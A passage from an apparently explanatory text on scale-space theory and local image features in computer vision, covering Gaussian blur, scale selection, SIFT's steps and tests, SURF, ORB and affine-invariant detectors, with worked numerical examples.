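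A footnote in Witkin's paper matters more for invariance. If the blur axis is logarithmic, stretching the signal only shifts its scale space along that axis. The log-polar grid also turned a change of size into a shift, but for the whole picture at once.

### Why the blur is Gaussian

The simplest way to blur an image is to replace each pixel with the plain average of its neighbourhood. If the pixels form the stripes 1 0 1 0 1 0, averaging neighbouring pairs gives 1/2 everywhere, which removes the stripes. But averaging each pixel with its two neighbours gives 1/3 where there was a 1 and 2/3 where there was a 0, so the wider blur brings the stripes back with light and dark exchanged.

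Koenderink (1984), in *The Structure of Images*, ruled this out by requiring that everything in a blurred image have a source in the sharper ones, a requirement called causality. As the blur grows, brightness must therefore not rise at the top of a light spot or fall at the bottom of a dark one. The Laplacian, written ∇², is the sum of the second derivatives in the horizontal and vertical directions. It is negative at the top of a light spot and positive at the bottom of a dark one, so the rate at which brightness changes with blur must have the same sign as the Laplacian at these points.

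Koenderink then argued that light and dark spots could be anywhere in an image nobody has seen yet, so the relation has to hold everywhere. If the blurring also works identically at every place and in every direction, the ratio between the two quantities can depend only on the amount of blur. Relabelling the blur axis makes that ratio constant, which gives

∂L/∂t = ½ ∇²L

where L is the blurred image. This is the diffusion equation, which also describes heat spreading through a metal plate. Its solution is the original image convolved with a Gaussian of variance t. A blur of 3 pixels followed by a blur of 4 is the same as a single blur of 5, since 9 + 16 = 25.

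The uniqueness of the Gaussian depends on the assumptions. Lindeberg (2026), in *An axiomatic theory of spatial and spatio-temporal receptive fields*, lists four main ones:

- The blurring is linear.
- It treats every point alike.
- Going from any blur to a larger one is an operation of the same form.
- Values at local maxima never rise, and values at local minima never fall.

These requirements still allow elliptical Gaussians, which blur more in one direction than another. Also requiring that all directions be treated equally leaves only the round Gaussian. Dropping linearity allows other methods, such as diffusion that slows down at strong edges.

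"No new structure" is also a weaker guarantee than it sounds. Koenderink wrote that the number of light and dark spots cannot increase with blur, which is true of one-dimensional signals but not of pictures. If brightness is treated as height, a picture can contain a narrow ridge that climbs steadily from a broad low hill to a higher one. The low hill has no summit of its own, because the ridge leads upwards from it. Blurring lowers the narrow ridge faster than the broad hill, so a dip opens between the hills and the low hill becomes a new maximum. It is no brighter than before, so the fourth assumption still holds.

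Koenderink's paper introduced the theory to most Western researchers, but it was not the first. According to the lecture notes *Linear Diffusion*, it became clear in the 1990s that scale space had already been invented in Japan in the 1960s. Lindeberg credits the invention to a 1962 paper by Taizo Iijima on the normalisation of patterns, published in Japanese in the same year as Hu's moment invariants.

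### Measuring a blob

Scale space turns one picture into many, each blurred by a different amount, but does not by itself give the size of anything. A program still has to select which picture to use at each point. Lindeberg's method takes a measurement at every level of blur and selects the level where the measurement is largest.

Derivatives can't be used directly to find a structure's size, because blurring flattens the image and shrinks them. Lindeberg therefore multiplies each derivative by a power of the blur width σ. The basic version uses σ for a first derivative and σ², also written t, for a second. A second derivative is measured in brightness per square pixel and t in square pixels, so their product is measured in brightness alone.

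A round blob whose brightness is exp(−r²/2t₀) at distance r from its centre shows how this works. Its width is √t₀.

1. Blurring adds variances, so the blob's variance becomes t₀ + t. The same total brightness is now spread over a larger area, and the height falls from 1 to t₀/(t₀ + t).
2. At the centre of a Gaussian blob, the second derivative in each direction is minus the height divided by the variance. There are two directions, so the Laplacian has size 2t₀/(t₀ + t)².
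3. Multiplying by t gives the normalised response, 2t₀t/(t₀ + t)².
4. The slope of this expression with respect to t has the sign of t₀ − t. The response therefore rises until t = t₀ and falls afterwards, and its peak value is 2t₀²/(2t₀)² = 1/2.

A blob of width 4 pixels thus peaks at a blur of 4. If it doubles in size, it peaks at a blur of 8 with the same value:

| Blur in pixels | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
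|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width 4, Laplacian alone | 0.111 | 0.080 | 0.031 | 0.005 | 0.0004 |
| Width 4, normalised | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Width 8, normalised | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

The last row is the row above it moved one column to the right, as Witkin's footnote predicts.

The blur at the peak is equivariant, since it doubles when the blob doubles in size, while the height of the peak is invariant to size. The height is not invariant to contrast, because a blob twice as bright gives twice the response at every blur, though the peak stays at the same blur. A program can use the selected blur to bring both blobs to a standard form, which meets Pitts and McCulloch's requirement that the number used for this be equivariant. It cuts out a window six times as wide as the selected blur, 24 pixels for the small blob and 48 for the large one, and rescales both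 windows to a common size, so that they contain the same picture. Rescaling removes the difference between a large clock and a small one, but the program can keep the selected blur when the task needs that difference.

The selected blur is proportional to the size of the structure, by a factor that depends on the kind of structure. For a uniform disc of radius R the blur is R/√2, and for parallel waves it is 0.225 times the wavelength. Matching only requires that the factor be the same in both photographs.

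Lindeberg proved that the method works for any pattern. An image enlarged by a factor s, at blur sσ, is exactly an enlarged copy of the original at blur σ. Its first derivatives are smaller by a factor s because the same change in brightness happens over a longer distance. The normalisation multiplies them by a blur that is s times larger, which cancels the reduction. The same happens for higher derivatives, so every peak in the original has a counterpart in the enlargement. Lindeberg also proved that only normalising by powers of the blur preserves this correspondence. With powers lower than the basic ones, the heights of the peaks depend on the pattern's size, but the peaks still occur at corresponding blurs.

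A program finds blobs in a photograph by looking for points where the normalised response peaks in both position and blur. Lindeberg ran this search on a photograph of a sunflower field and drew circles for the 250 strongest peaks, with radii proportional to the selected blur. The circles followed the flowers from the large ones in front to the small ones behind. For two of the flowers, the ratio of the selected blurs was roughly equal to the ratio of the flowers' diameters. Lindeberg presents scale selection as a working assumption for when nothing else is known about the image, and says its usefulness has to be tested on each problem.

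### Crowley and Parker's teapots

Crowley and Parker (1983) ran a similar search on real images before this theory existed. In *A Representation for Shape Based on Peaks and Ridges*, they subtracted each blurred copy of an image from the next, which leaves the structures of roughly one size. They then found the peaks at every level and linked neighbouring ones into a tree. The largest peak along a branch marked the position and size of a shape. SIFT later used the same subtraction as a faster substitute for the normalised Laplacian.

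They tested the matching on two images of a teapot, one 1.36 times larger than the other. The largest peak at the coarsest level gave a first estimate of relative size and position, which limited the possible matches at finer levels. The blur grew by a factor of √2 (about 1.41) from one level to the next, close to the ratio of the teapots' sizes, so levels 7 and 6 of the small teapot corresponded to levels 8 and 7 of the large one.

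Steps this large give only a rough estimate of size. Koenderink thought the pyramids of the time, which also discard pixels as the blur grows, were much too coarse to represent scale space properly, but he admitted that the algorithms built on them were powerful. He calculated that storing the whole scale space to 1% accuracy, with samples spaced evenly in the logarithm of the blur, takes about seven times as many samples as the original image.

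### Where the estimate fails

The proof assumes a continuous image that extends forever. In a real image, the pixels set the smallest size a structure can have, and the frame sets the largest. Koenderink calls these limits the inner and outer scale.

Near the inner scale, the camera's blur distorts the measurement. If the lens and sensor add a blur of 1 pixel, the response to a blob of width 4 peaks at a scale of √(16 + 1), or 4.1. From four times as far away, the blob has width 1 and the response peaks at √(1 + 1), or 1.4. The estimated change in size is then a factor of 2.9 instead of 4. Replacing derivatives with differences between pixels also adds error. *Approximation properties relative to continuous scale space for hybrid discretizations* (2024) tests different replacements by how well they recover known sizes.

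Near the image border, a wide kernel extends past the available pixels. One can fill in the missing values or, as Koenderink did, subtract a smooth surface that matches the image along its edge, so that the remainder is zero there. The responses near the border depend partly on this choice, and a structure about as large as the frame may have no reliable peak.

Many structures have more than one size. Lindeberg found that two sets of waves crossing at right angles gave a single peak when their wavelengths were similar, and two when one wavelength was more than about 2.4 times the other. Lowe reports that a long ellipse also gives two peaks, one near each end. As an ellipse lengthens, its single peak must at some point split in two, and near that point a small disturbance can change the number of peaks.

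Other structures have no size. If the brightness steps up by 1 across a straight edge, the slope at the edge after a blur of σ is 0.40/σ, so the normalised slope is 0.40 at every blur. For a soft edge, the normalised slope rises towards 0.40 as the blur increases but never peaks. Lindeberg multiplies the slope by a lower power of σ for edges, which gives a soft edge a peak, but the response of a perfectly sharp edge falls steadily as the blur increases.

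Neighbouring structures interfere with each other. In heart scans, Koenderink notes, the left and right ventricles may merge when the blur is too strong. Two blobs of width 4 whose centres are 16 pixels apart become a single light spot at a blur of about 7. Even before they merge, each affects the other's measurement, so the response at either centre peaks at a blur of 3.7 instead of 4. This is harmless if both blobs appear in both photographs, because everything scales together, but it matters if the neighbour belongs to the background and the object has moved in front of something else. Unlike with Hu's moments, only a neighbour that is close compared with the blur has this effect.

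### Tilted surfaces and the visual cortex

Moving the camera closer changes an object's image size equally in all directions, but moving it sideways does not. If a flat surface turns 60 degrees away from the camera, its image shrinks by half in one direction, and a round kernel no longer covers the same piece of the surface in both views. Lindeberg's recent theory uses the elliptical Gaussians that the four assumptions allow, so a round kernel of width 4 in the frontal view matches a 4-by-2 ellipse in the tilted one. The theory treats motion and the speed of events in a similar way. It assumes each surface is roughly flat within the kernel, and it excludes places where one object hides another. Some neural networks now use Gaussian derivatives as well. In *Scale-invariant Gaussian derivative residual networks*, Perzanowski and Lindeberg (2026) trained such networks at one size and tested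 them over a fourfold range of sizes.

Lindeberg also proposes that the theory describes the brain's visual system. If the visual cortex matches views in this way, its cells should respond to patterns that vary in elongation as well as in size and direction. A 2026 study of mice that Lindeberg co-authored reported measurements consistent with this, but they are weak support because cells could vary in elongation for other reasons. The prediction about size is also hard to test, because the theory allows for the early visual cortex representing only the finest scales, with later stages representing the coarser ones.

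## SIFT step by step

The scale-invariant feature transform, or SIFT, picks out many small patches in a photograph, brings each one to a standard position, size and orientation, and summarises it in 128 numbers. A program can then match two photographs patch by patch, even if an object is smaller, rotated or partly covered in one. Lowe introduced the method in *Object Recognition from Local Scale-Invariant Features* (1999) and gave its full form in a 2004 paper.

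A keypoint is the centre of a patch, together with the patch's size and orientation. A program can find the same keypoint again in another picture of the same scene. A 500 by 500 pixel image typically gives about 2,000 keypoints.

| Step | Change it deals with |
|---|---|
| Find light and dark spots at every amount of blur | Position and size |
| Refine their positions, drop faint and edge-like ones | Noise |
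| Find the main gradient direction around each | Rotation within the picture |
| Pool the gradients over 16 small cells | Small distortions, such as those from a tilted view |
| Normalise, clip large values, normalise again | Contrast and some uneven lighting |

### Subtracting one blur from another

To find structures of every size, one could compute Lindeberg's normalised Laplacian at many amounts of blur. Lowe gets nearly the same result with Crowley and Parker's subtraction. The diffusion equation gives the rate at which an image changes as t = σ² increases. Measured against σ instead, that rate is σ∇²L. If one blur is k times another, the two blurred images therefore differ by roughly

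L(kσ) − L(σ) ≈ (kσ − σ) · σ∇²L = (k − 1) · σ²∇²L

Subtracting one blurred image from another gives a difference of Gaussians, which is the normalised Laplacian multiplied by k − 1. This factor does not move the peaks as long as k is the same at every level. The subtraction takes very little computation because later steps need the blurred images anyway.

Lowe uses three levels for each doubling of the blur, so k is about 1.26. For a round Gaussian blob of width 4 and height 1, the largest difference at the centre is between blurs of 3.56 and 4.49. The height falls by 0.115 between them, from 0.5575 to 0.4425. A blob twice as wide gives the same drop between blurs of 7.13 and 8.98. After each doubling, the program keeps every second pixel in each row and column and continues on the smaller image, which has a quarter of the pixels.

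A candidate keypoint is a pixel in a difference image whose value is higher than those of all 26 neighbours, or lower than all of them. Eight neighbours surround it in the same image, nine are in the next finer image, and nine are in the next coarser one. Most pixels fail after a few comparisons, so the search is fast.

Lowe tested between one and eight levels per doubling of scale and measured repeatability, the share of keypoints that the program finds again at the corresponding place and size after the image has changed. Repeatability was highest with three levels. Finer steps revealed many more peaks, but the extra ones were less stable. The total number of correct matches still rose, so finer steps can be worthwhile when there is computing time to spare.

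### Refining positions and dropping weak points

The comparison with neighbours locates a candidate only to the nearest pixel and the nearest level of blur. In an image halved three times, one pixel spans eight original pixels, so the error can be several pixels. To reduce it, Lowe fits a quadratic curve to the values around the candidate and takes the curve's peak, a method Brown developed after the first version of SIFT.

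Suppose three neighbouring values in one dimension are 0.10, 0.14 and 0.12. The slope at the middle one is (0.12 − 0.10)/2 = 0.01, and the second derivative is 0.10 − 2 × 0.14 + 0.12 = −0.06. The slope reaches zero at the peak, which is 0.01/0.06, or one sixth, of a pixel to the right of the middle sample. SIFT does this calculation for both image directions and the blur at once. If the peak is more than half a step away, the program moves to the neighbouring sample and repeats the fit.

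The program then discards candidates whose fitted value is below 0.03, on a scale where image brightness runs from 0 to 1. In Lowe's example, an image of 233 by 189 pixels, this reduces 832 candidates to 729. The threshold makes the detector depend on contrast. If the contrast halves, a spot's value can drop from 0.05 to 0.025, so the program discards it and later normalisation cannot recover it.

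Candidates along edges are also a problem. A long edge gives a strong response, but the peak can slide along it with a little noise. At such a point the difference image curves sharply across the edge and only slightly along it. If the two curvatures are a and b, the program checks whether

(a + b)²/ab < 12.1

A round spot has equal curvatures and scores 4. With curvatures of 20 and 1, the score is 441/20, or about 22. This is above the limit of 12.1, which corresponds to a ratio of 10 between the curvatures, so the program drops the point. The program computes a + b and ab directly from the second derivatives, without finding the directions of greatest and least curvature. The score stays the same when the picture is rotated or its contrast changes. In the example image, the edge test leaves 536 keypoints.

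### Choosing an orientation

SIFT computes the image gradients around each keypoint, using the blurred image whose scale is closest to the keypoint's. It sorts the gradients by direction into a histogram of 36 bins, each 10 degrees wide, giving more weight to gradients that are stronger or closer to the keypoint. The highest bin gives the keypoint's orientation, which SIFT refines by fitting a parabola to that bin and its two neighbours.

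If the picture turns by 30 degrees, the histogram shifts by three bins. The orientation therefore turns with the picture (it is equivariant), and measuring all other directions relative to it removes the effect of the rotation. Schmid and Mohr had instead used rotation-invariant measurements. Lowe objected that this limits which measurements can be used and discards information, whereas putting the patch in a standard form leaves all of it available.

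At the corner of a white square, however, the arrows point in two perpendicular directions with nearly equal strength. Slight noise can change which direction is stronger and so turn the patch by 90 degrees, as with the nearly square tile. Lowe avoids this by creating an additional keypoint, at the same place and size, for any other peak at least 80% as high as the highest. Both orientations are available in each photograph, so it doesn't matter which is stronger. Only about 15% of points receive more than one orientation, but they make matching considerably more stable.

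SIFT keeps the candidate orientations separate instead of combining them in a weighted compromise, as Dym and colleagues do. This preserves the detail of each but gives the program more keypoints to compare. A peak near the 80% limit can still pass in one photograph and not the other, but SIFT keeps the highest peak either way, so the point usually remains usable.

The patent on SIFT, Lowe's *Method and apparatus for identifying scale invariant features in an image*, also describes a simpler way to find the orientation, by adding up the gradient vectors. This would fail on a short bright bar, because the vectors on its two long sides point towards each other and cancel. A histogram of the gradient directions has two peaks, 180 degrees apart, which give two keypoints.

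### Pooling gradients over small cells

Even after these steps, details inside the patch may be in slightly different places in the two photographs, either because the surface tilted or because the program estimated the keypoint's position slightly wrong. Comparing the patches pixel by pixel would be very sensitive to these shifts.

SIFT pools gradients within small cells, a local form of averaging over transformations. It places a grid of 16 by 16 samples over the patch, scaled to the keypoint's size and rotated to its orientation, and divides the grid into 16 cells of 4 by 4 samples. In each cell, it adds up the gradient magnitudes in eight direction bins, 45 degrees apart. The resulting 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers form the SIFT descriptor.

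An edge can move by up to four samples and still contribute to the same cell. To prevent a sudden change when it crosses into the next cell, the program splits each arrow among nearby cells and directions according to how close they are. An arrow at 30 degrees gives one third of its length to the 0-degree bin and two thirds to the 45-degree bin. An arrow of length 1 at the centre of a cell contributes 1 to that cell and 0 to the next. If it moves one sample sideways, the contributions become 0.75 and 0.25, a squared difference of 0.125. Comparing sample by sample would give 2.

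A Gaussian window gives less weight to gradients near the edge of the patch, where errors in the patch's estimated size or orientation cause the largest shifts.

Pooling discards most of the spatial arrangement within each cell. If a horizontal edge and a vertical edge in the same cell swap places, the cell's eight numbers hardly change. The descriptor keeps the arrangement of the sixteen cells, so a patch with an edge on the left still gets a different descriptor from one with the same edge on the right.

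Lowe took the idea of letting gradients shift position from *Complex cells and Object Recognition*, an unpublished preprint by Edelman, Intrator and Poggio (1997). A complex cell is a neuron in the visual cortex that responds to an edge in a certain direction anywhere within a small region. Edelman and colleagues simulated such cells and used their outputs to recognise computer models of objects from new angles. According to Lowe, allowing this shift raised recognition from 35% to 94% for objects rotated by 20 degrees in depth (out of the picture plane). The preprint gives 94% as the average for 20 everyday objects, over viewpoints up to 20 degrees from a stored view in each direction. For 15 kinds of four-legged animal, which look more alike, it gives 84%.

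Lowe kept the principle but not the simulated neurons. The first version of SIFT also pooled gradients, but at two levels of the pyramid. It used a 4 by 4 grid at one level and a 2 by 2 grid at the other, which gave a descriptor of 160 numbers.

### Normalising for light

Adding the same amount of brightness to every pixel doesn't change the gradients. Multiplying every pixel by a constant multiplies all 128 numbers by the same amount, so the program cancels this by dividing each number by the square root of the sum of their squares.

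Real changes in lighting are rarely this uniform. When a lamp moves, some surfaces become much brighter than others, and glare can saturate the camera. This changes the lengths of some gradients a lot, but their directions less. So after normalising, the program reduces every number above 0.2 to 0.2, then normalises again. Lowe chose this limit by testing images of the same solid objects under different lights.

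Suppose a descriptor has 25 entries of 0.2 and zeros elsewhere, and glare makes one of the 25 five times larger. After the first normalisation, that entry is 0.71 and the other 24 have shrunk to 0.14. Clipping and normalising again brings them to 0.27 and 0.196, close to their original values. The distance between the descriptors before and after the glare is 0.59 without clipping and 0.08 with it. However, the clipped descriptor no longer records how much an exceptionally strong edge stands out.

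### Lowe's tests

Lowe tested SIFT on 32 images, including outdoor scenes, faces, aerial photographs and industrial images. He rotated, resized and stretched them by computer, changed their brightness and contrast, and added noise. Because the changes were synthetic, he knew exactly where each keypoint should appear in the altered image. A keypoint counted as found again if its size was right to within a factor of √2 and its position to within the width of its own blur. To test the descriptors, he matched each one to the closest of about 40,000 keypoints from the 32 images.

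The first version went through a similar test on 20 images with about 15,000 keypoints. The percentages below, from Lowe, show how many keypoints the program found again:

| Change to the image | Right position and size | Right orientation as well |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast raised by a factor of 1.2 | 89.0% | 86.6% |
| Rotation by 20 degrees | 85.4% | 81.0% |
| Reduction to 0.7 of the size | 85.1% | 80.3% |
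| Stretch by a factor of 1.2 | 83.5% | 76.1% |
| Stretch by a factor of 1.5 | 77.7% | 65.0% |

Rotation and resizing each lost around 15% of the keypoints, though in theory they should lose none. That is not much more than the 11% lost to a small change in contrast. SIFT does not normalize for stretching, which did more damage. The orientation suffered most because stretching changes the directions of the gradients by different amounts.

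The later version found the orientation reliably. When Lowe added noise of up to 10% of the brightness range to every pixel, 95% of the keypoints found at the right place and size still had an orientation within 15 degrees of the correct one.

Lowe chose the size of the descriptor by testing on a hard case, a flat surface tilted by 50 degrees with 4% noise. A single histogram for the whole patch did very badly because it did not distinguish enough patches. Results improved up to a grid of 4 by 4 cells with eight directions. Beyond that, more cells or directions could make matching worse, since smaller cells tolerate less distortion. In some easier cases, with less tilt or noise, 5 by 5 cells did slightly better, so the best amount of pooling depends on how much distortion is expected.

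With the chosen descriptor, more than half of the keypoints were still matched correctly at tilts of up to 50 degrees. Other researchers were building detectors that also standardised the tilt. These detectors worked better for steeper views but were slower and found fewer keypoints.

Lowe then tested how database size affected matching, using 112 images, a 30-degree tilt and 2% noise. Accuracy fell only slightly as the number of wrong candidates grew. The program correctly matched nearly all the keypoints that it had detected again at the right position and orientation. Improving the descriptor alone therefore could not have fixed most failures, because they came from earlier steps, where the program had missed the keypoint in the second image or given it a different orientation.

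Stretching a flat picture, as these tests did, does not reproduce what happens when a camera moves around a solid object, where parts disappear and shadows change. Lowe acknowledged that systematic tests with real changes of viewpoint and light were still needed. A small test in 1999 used two photographs of one scene, lit first from the upper left and then from the centre right. The program verified 273 matches, but Lowe noted that none appeared in some places where highlights or shadows had moved, such as the shiny top of a camera.

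### The ratio test

For each descriptor in a new image, the program finds the closest descriptor in the database. Many of these matches are wrong because background keypoints may have no counterpart in the database. Rejecting every match above a fixed distance does not work well because some patches are much more distinctive than others.

Lowe instead divides the distance to the closest descriptor by the distance to the second closest. Distances of 0.30 and 0.50 give a ratio of 0.6, so the best match stands out, while 0.30 and 0.32 give 0.94, so the match is probably accidental. When the database has several pictures of the same object, the second descriptor has to come from a different object. Rejecting ratios above 0.8 removed 90% of the false matches and fewer than 5% of the correct ones on images with random changes of size and orientation, a 30-degree tilt and 2% noise.

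If 200 of 1,000 matches are correct, these rates would leave at least 190 correct matches and about 80 false ones, raising the share of correct matches from 20% to about 70%. The test also discards correct matches on repeated structures, such as the identical windows of an office block, because the second-best match is nearly as good as the best.

*Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a textbook that an AI model wrote under Birchfield's direction, includes a worked example with code that readers can run. The program rotates a photograph by 35 degrees and shrinks it to 0.7 of its size. SIFT finds 723 keypoints in the original and 365 in the altered copy. A slightly stricter ratio limit of 0.75 keeps 191 matches. Because the transformation is known, the program can check each match, and 175 (92%) are correct.

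The reduced copy has only 365 keypoints, so about half of the 723 in the original cannot have a counterpart of their own, which helps explain the small number of matches. The example is easy because rotation and resizing are the changes that SIFT standardises.

Finding the exact closest match was also slow, because with 128 numbers per descriptor, no known method was faster than checking every entry. Lowe instead used an approximate search that examines the most promising parts of the database first and stops after 200 candidates. With 100,000 keypoints, it was about a hundred times faster than exact search and lost fewer than 5% of the correct matches.

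### Recognising an object from three matches

Even after the ratio test, fewer than 1% of the matches in an image may belong to a particular object, and the rest belong to other objects or the background. The correct matches can be identified because they place the object in the same location.

Each keypoint has a position, a size and an orientation, so a single match is enough to predict all three for the whole object. If a stored keypoint has a blur of 4 and an orientation of 20 degrees, and its match in the new image has a blur of 2 and an orientation of 65 degrees, the object should appear at half its stored size and turned by 45 degrees. The keypoint's location in the stored image then determines where the rest of the object should be.

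Lowe's program uses a technique called the Hough transform, in which every match votes for the rotation, size and position it predicts for the object. The program groups votes whose rotations agree to within about 30 degrees, sizes to within a factor of 2, and positions to within a quarter of the object's width or height, whichever is larger. Each vote also counts in neighbouring groups, so that a boundary between groups does not separate similar predictions. Correct matches collect in the same group, while wrong ones mostly scatter.

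For every group of at least three, the program calculates how the stored picture would have to shift, turn, resize and stretch to fit the new image. A stored point (x, y) goes to

u = m₁x + m₂y + p

v = m₃x + m₄y + q

These equations have six unknowns, and each match supplies values for u and v, so three matches determine the answer if they do not lie on one line. Any three such matches have an exact solution, even if they are wrong, so they are evidence that the object is there only if their sizes and orientations also agree with that solution. The program removes matches that disagree, solves the equations again, and looks for further matches in the predicted places.

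Finally, the program estimates how many matches would have agreed by chance, and accepts the object only if the probability that it is present exceeds 98%. According to Lowe, three matches can be enough for an object that takes up a small part of the image. A large object in a heavily textured image may need as many as ten, because more matches are likely to agree by chance.

A typical object has dozens of keypoints, so the three needed for recognition can remain visible even when most of the object is hidden. In one of Lowe's examples, SIFT found a toy train and a toy frog behind other objects in a crowded scene. Hu's moments could not have done this. In SIFT, covering a patch removes its keypoint, but patches well away from the covering object keep the same descriptors. LEWIS could also recognise partly hidden objects, but it needed unbroken edges to group its lines, whereas SIFT forms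 its groups only after matching.

The theorem that solid objects have no general invariant also applies to SIFT. SIFT describes each view separately, and its descriptors change when a solid object turns far enough. Lowe reports that it reliably recognises textured flat surfaces tilted by up to 50 degrees, but solid objects only when they are rotated by up to about 30 degrees. He also found that changes in lighting disrupted recognition more for solid objects. The remedy is to store several views of each object. If the views are 30 degrees apart, a new photograph is never more than 15 degrees from the nearest one. Recognising all the objects in an example image took less than 0.3 seconds on an ordinary 2004 computer.

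### The patent, SURF and ORB

The University of British Columbia held the US patent on SIFT. It covered the main steps, from subtracting blurred images to describing the area around each peak and using the descriptions to locate an object. The provisional application dates from 8 March 1999, the patent office granted Lowe the patent on 23 March 2004, and it expired on 7 March 2020, as Lowe notes in *The SIFT Keypoint Detector*.

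*Speeded-Up Robust Features (SURF)*, by Bay, Ess and colleagues, introduced a faster method that replaces the Gaussian kernels with blocks of constant weight. It first computes running totals over the image. For the row 1 1 2 2 0, the totals are 1, 2, 4, 6 and 6, so the sum of the second to fourth pixels is 6 − 1 = 5. In two dimensions, three additions or subtractions give the sum over an upright rectangle of any size. SURF can therefore look for large structures by enlarging the filter instead of blurring and shrinking the image.

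SURF also needs only 64 numbers per keypoint. In each of 16 cells, it adds up the horizontal and vertical differences in brightness, and separately their absolute values. To save more time, it compares light spots only with light spots and dark ones only with dark ones. Its square filters weaken its invariance to rotation. Bay and colleagues found that repeatability was best near multiples of 90 degrees and dropped halfway between them. They also offer an upright version for cameras that stay level, which skips the orientation step.

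SIFT and SURF have different strengths, according to *Scale Invariant Feature Transform* (Lindeberg, 2012), an encyclopaedia article with later additions. Lindeberg tested idealised versions of both on pictures of 12 posters, with size changes of up to a factor of 6 and tilts of up to 45 degrees. SURF's keypoint detector did better than SIFT's, which partly offset the advantage of SIFT's descriptor. SURF finds keypoints from the product of the two curvatures, which is small along an edge. SIFT uses the difference of Gaussians, which approximates their sum and can be large along an edge, so SIFT needs a separate test for edges.

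*ORB* (Rublee, Rabaud and colleagues, 2011) reduced the computation further. It finds corners with a detector called FAST, keeps the strongest, and repeats the search on smaller copies of the image to cover different sizes. It sets the orientation by the line from the corner to the patch's centre of gravity, the same quantity that Hu, like Pitts and McCulloch, had used to centre a whole picture. Its descriptor is a string of ones and zeros, each recording which of two places in the patch is brighter. To compare two strings, a program only has to count the positions where they differ.

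ORB was also free to use. The documentation of OpenCV, a widely used open-source computer vision library, recommends ORB as an alternative to SIFT and SURF for its speed, its matching performance and "mainly the patents". It still says that SIFT users have to pay, which has not been true since March 2020.

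## When more invariance helped and when it hurt: affine regions, visual words and HOG

SIFT brings each patch to a standard position, size and orientation, but it does not correct the squeezing that occurs when a surface tilts away from the camera. Around 2000, several groups built detectors that did. In later tests, the extra invariance helped with steep views but often made matching worse for milder ones. Results were similarly mixed when researchers moved from finding the same object again to recognizing what kind of object it was.

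### Two ways to remove rotation

Schmid and Mohr's *Local Greyvalue Invariants for Image Retrieval*, published two years before SIFT, described a system that took part of a picture and found the original among more than a thousand stored images. At each Harris corner, the system measured ten numbers, the blurred brightness and its derivatives up to third order, and combined them into nine that stay the same when the image rotates. One of the nine is the squared length of the gradient. If the gradient is (3, 4), this is 9 + 16 = 25, and it is still 25 if the picture turns so that the gradient becomes (5, 0). The others include the Laplacian and products of up to four derivatives.

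Going from ten numbers to nine can discard much more than the direction of the patch, even though a rotation has only one adjustable number, its angle. Six of the nine contain the gradient as a factor, so at the peak of a light spot, where the gradient is zero, those six are zero whatever the third derivatives are. That leaves three numbers to describe the patch. The loss matters less at Harris corners, which usually have a clear gradient, than it would at SIFT's light and dark spots.

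Other rotation-invariant descriptors lose the arrangement of the patch. *Local Features and Kernels for Classification of Texture and Object Categories* (Zhang, Marszałek and colleagues, 2007) tested one of them, RIFT, against SIFT. RIFT divides the patch into four rings, measures each gradient's direction relative to the outward direction at that point, and makes one histogram per ring. Turning one ring by 90 degrees while the other three stay put changes the picture but leaves RIFT's 32 numbers the same. SIFT measures every direction from the same assigned angle, so its descriptor changes and retains the information about arrangement that Lowe wanted to keep.

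In *A Performance Evaluation of Local Descriptors*, Mikolajczyk and Schmid compared ten descriptors on pairs of real photographs. The scenes were flat or the camera stayed in one place, so a single projective transformation predicted where each patch should reappear. Two patches corresponded if their shared area was more than half of the area they covered together. They scaled every patch to the same size and matched two patches if their descriptors were closer than some threshold. Raising the threshold produces more correct matches (higher recall) but also more false ones (lower precision), so they plotted recall against precision.

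Their own variant of SIFT, GLOH, came first in most of the tests, with SIFT close behind. GLOH replaces SIFT's square grid with 17 cells arranged in rings. In one example, where the camera had moved by more than 50 degrees, 747 patches had a counterpart in the other image. Of the 400 closest matches, 192 were correct with GLOH and only 44 with complex filters, which obtain rotation invariance by discarding phase, as Zernike moments do.

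The comparison closest to Schmid and Mohr's method tested two descriptors built from derivatives up to third order. One multiplied the derivatives into rotation-invariant products, and the other rotated the patch to its main gradient direction and then used the derivatives directly. The second did better, which surprised Mikolajczyk and Schmid because both were built from the same components. They blame the multiplication, which compounds errors. For example, if each of four derivatives is 10% too large, their product is 46% too large.

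Even when rotation was the only change, the invariant products did not perform best, although errors in the estimated angle cannot affect them. On photographs of a structured scene turned by 30 to 45 degrees, nearly all the descriptors performed alike, so errors in the angle must have had little effect. On scanned text, the invariant products and the complex filters failed, while SIFT and GLOH were among the best.

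As with rotation, reducing the patch to a standard form worked better for contrast than finding a formula that does not change. Dividing the higher derivatives by powers of the gradient cancels contrast exactly, and so does rescaling the patch to a standard mean and spread of brightness. The two methods are equivalent in theory, but the rescaled patches matched significantly better because ratios of derivatives amplify small errors.

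### Turning ellipses into circles

As in Lindeberg's theory, a round window in the frontal view has to become an ellipse in the tilted one. This is difficult because the program must find the ellipse from the tilted image alone.

*Scale & Affine Invariant Interest Point Detectors* (Mikolajczyk and Schmid, 2004) describes in detail the Harris-affine detector, which uses gradients to work out how to undo a tilt. Suppose that a pattern seen from the front has equally strong gradients in all directions. A 60-degree tilt that halves its apparent width doubles the horizontal gradients, because the same changes in brightness happen over half the distance. The average squared gradient is then four times as large horizontally as vertically. The square root of 4 is 2, so stretching the patch to twice its width undoes the tilt. For slanted directions, the detector uses a two-by-two matrix of these averages,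 called the second-moment matrix, and takes its matrix square root.

The first estimate is slightly wrong, because the program computed it in a round window that covered the wrong piece of surface. It therefore goes through a loop:

1. Start from a Harris corner and select its size with the normalised Laplacian.
2. Compute the second-moment matrix and stretch the patch accordingly.
3. Find the corner again in the stretched patch, since its position may have moved.
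4. Repeat until the averages in the two main directions agree to within 5%.

This usually takes fewer than ten rounds. About 40% of the starting points fail, either because they have no clear size or because the ellipse becomes too elongated. After the program merges duplicates, 20 to 30% of the starting points remain.

Both views of the patch are now circular and differ only by a rotation. The gradient averages are equal in all directions, so they cannot determine the rotation, and the program uses the main gradient direction instead, as SIFT does. The drawback is that an oval mark on a wall and a round one may end up as the same circle. Hu's affine moments have a similar weakness.

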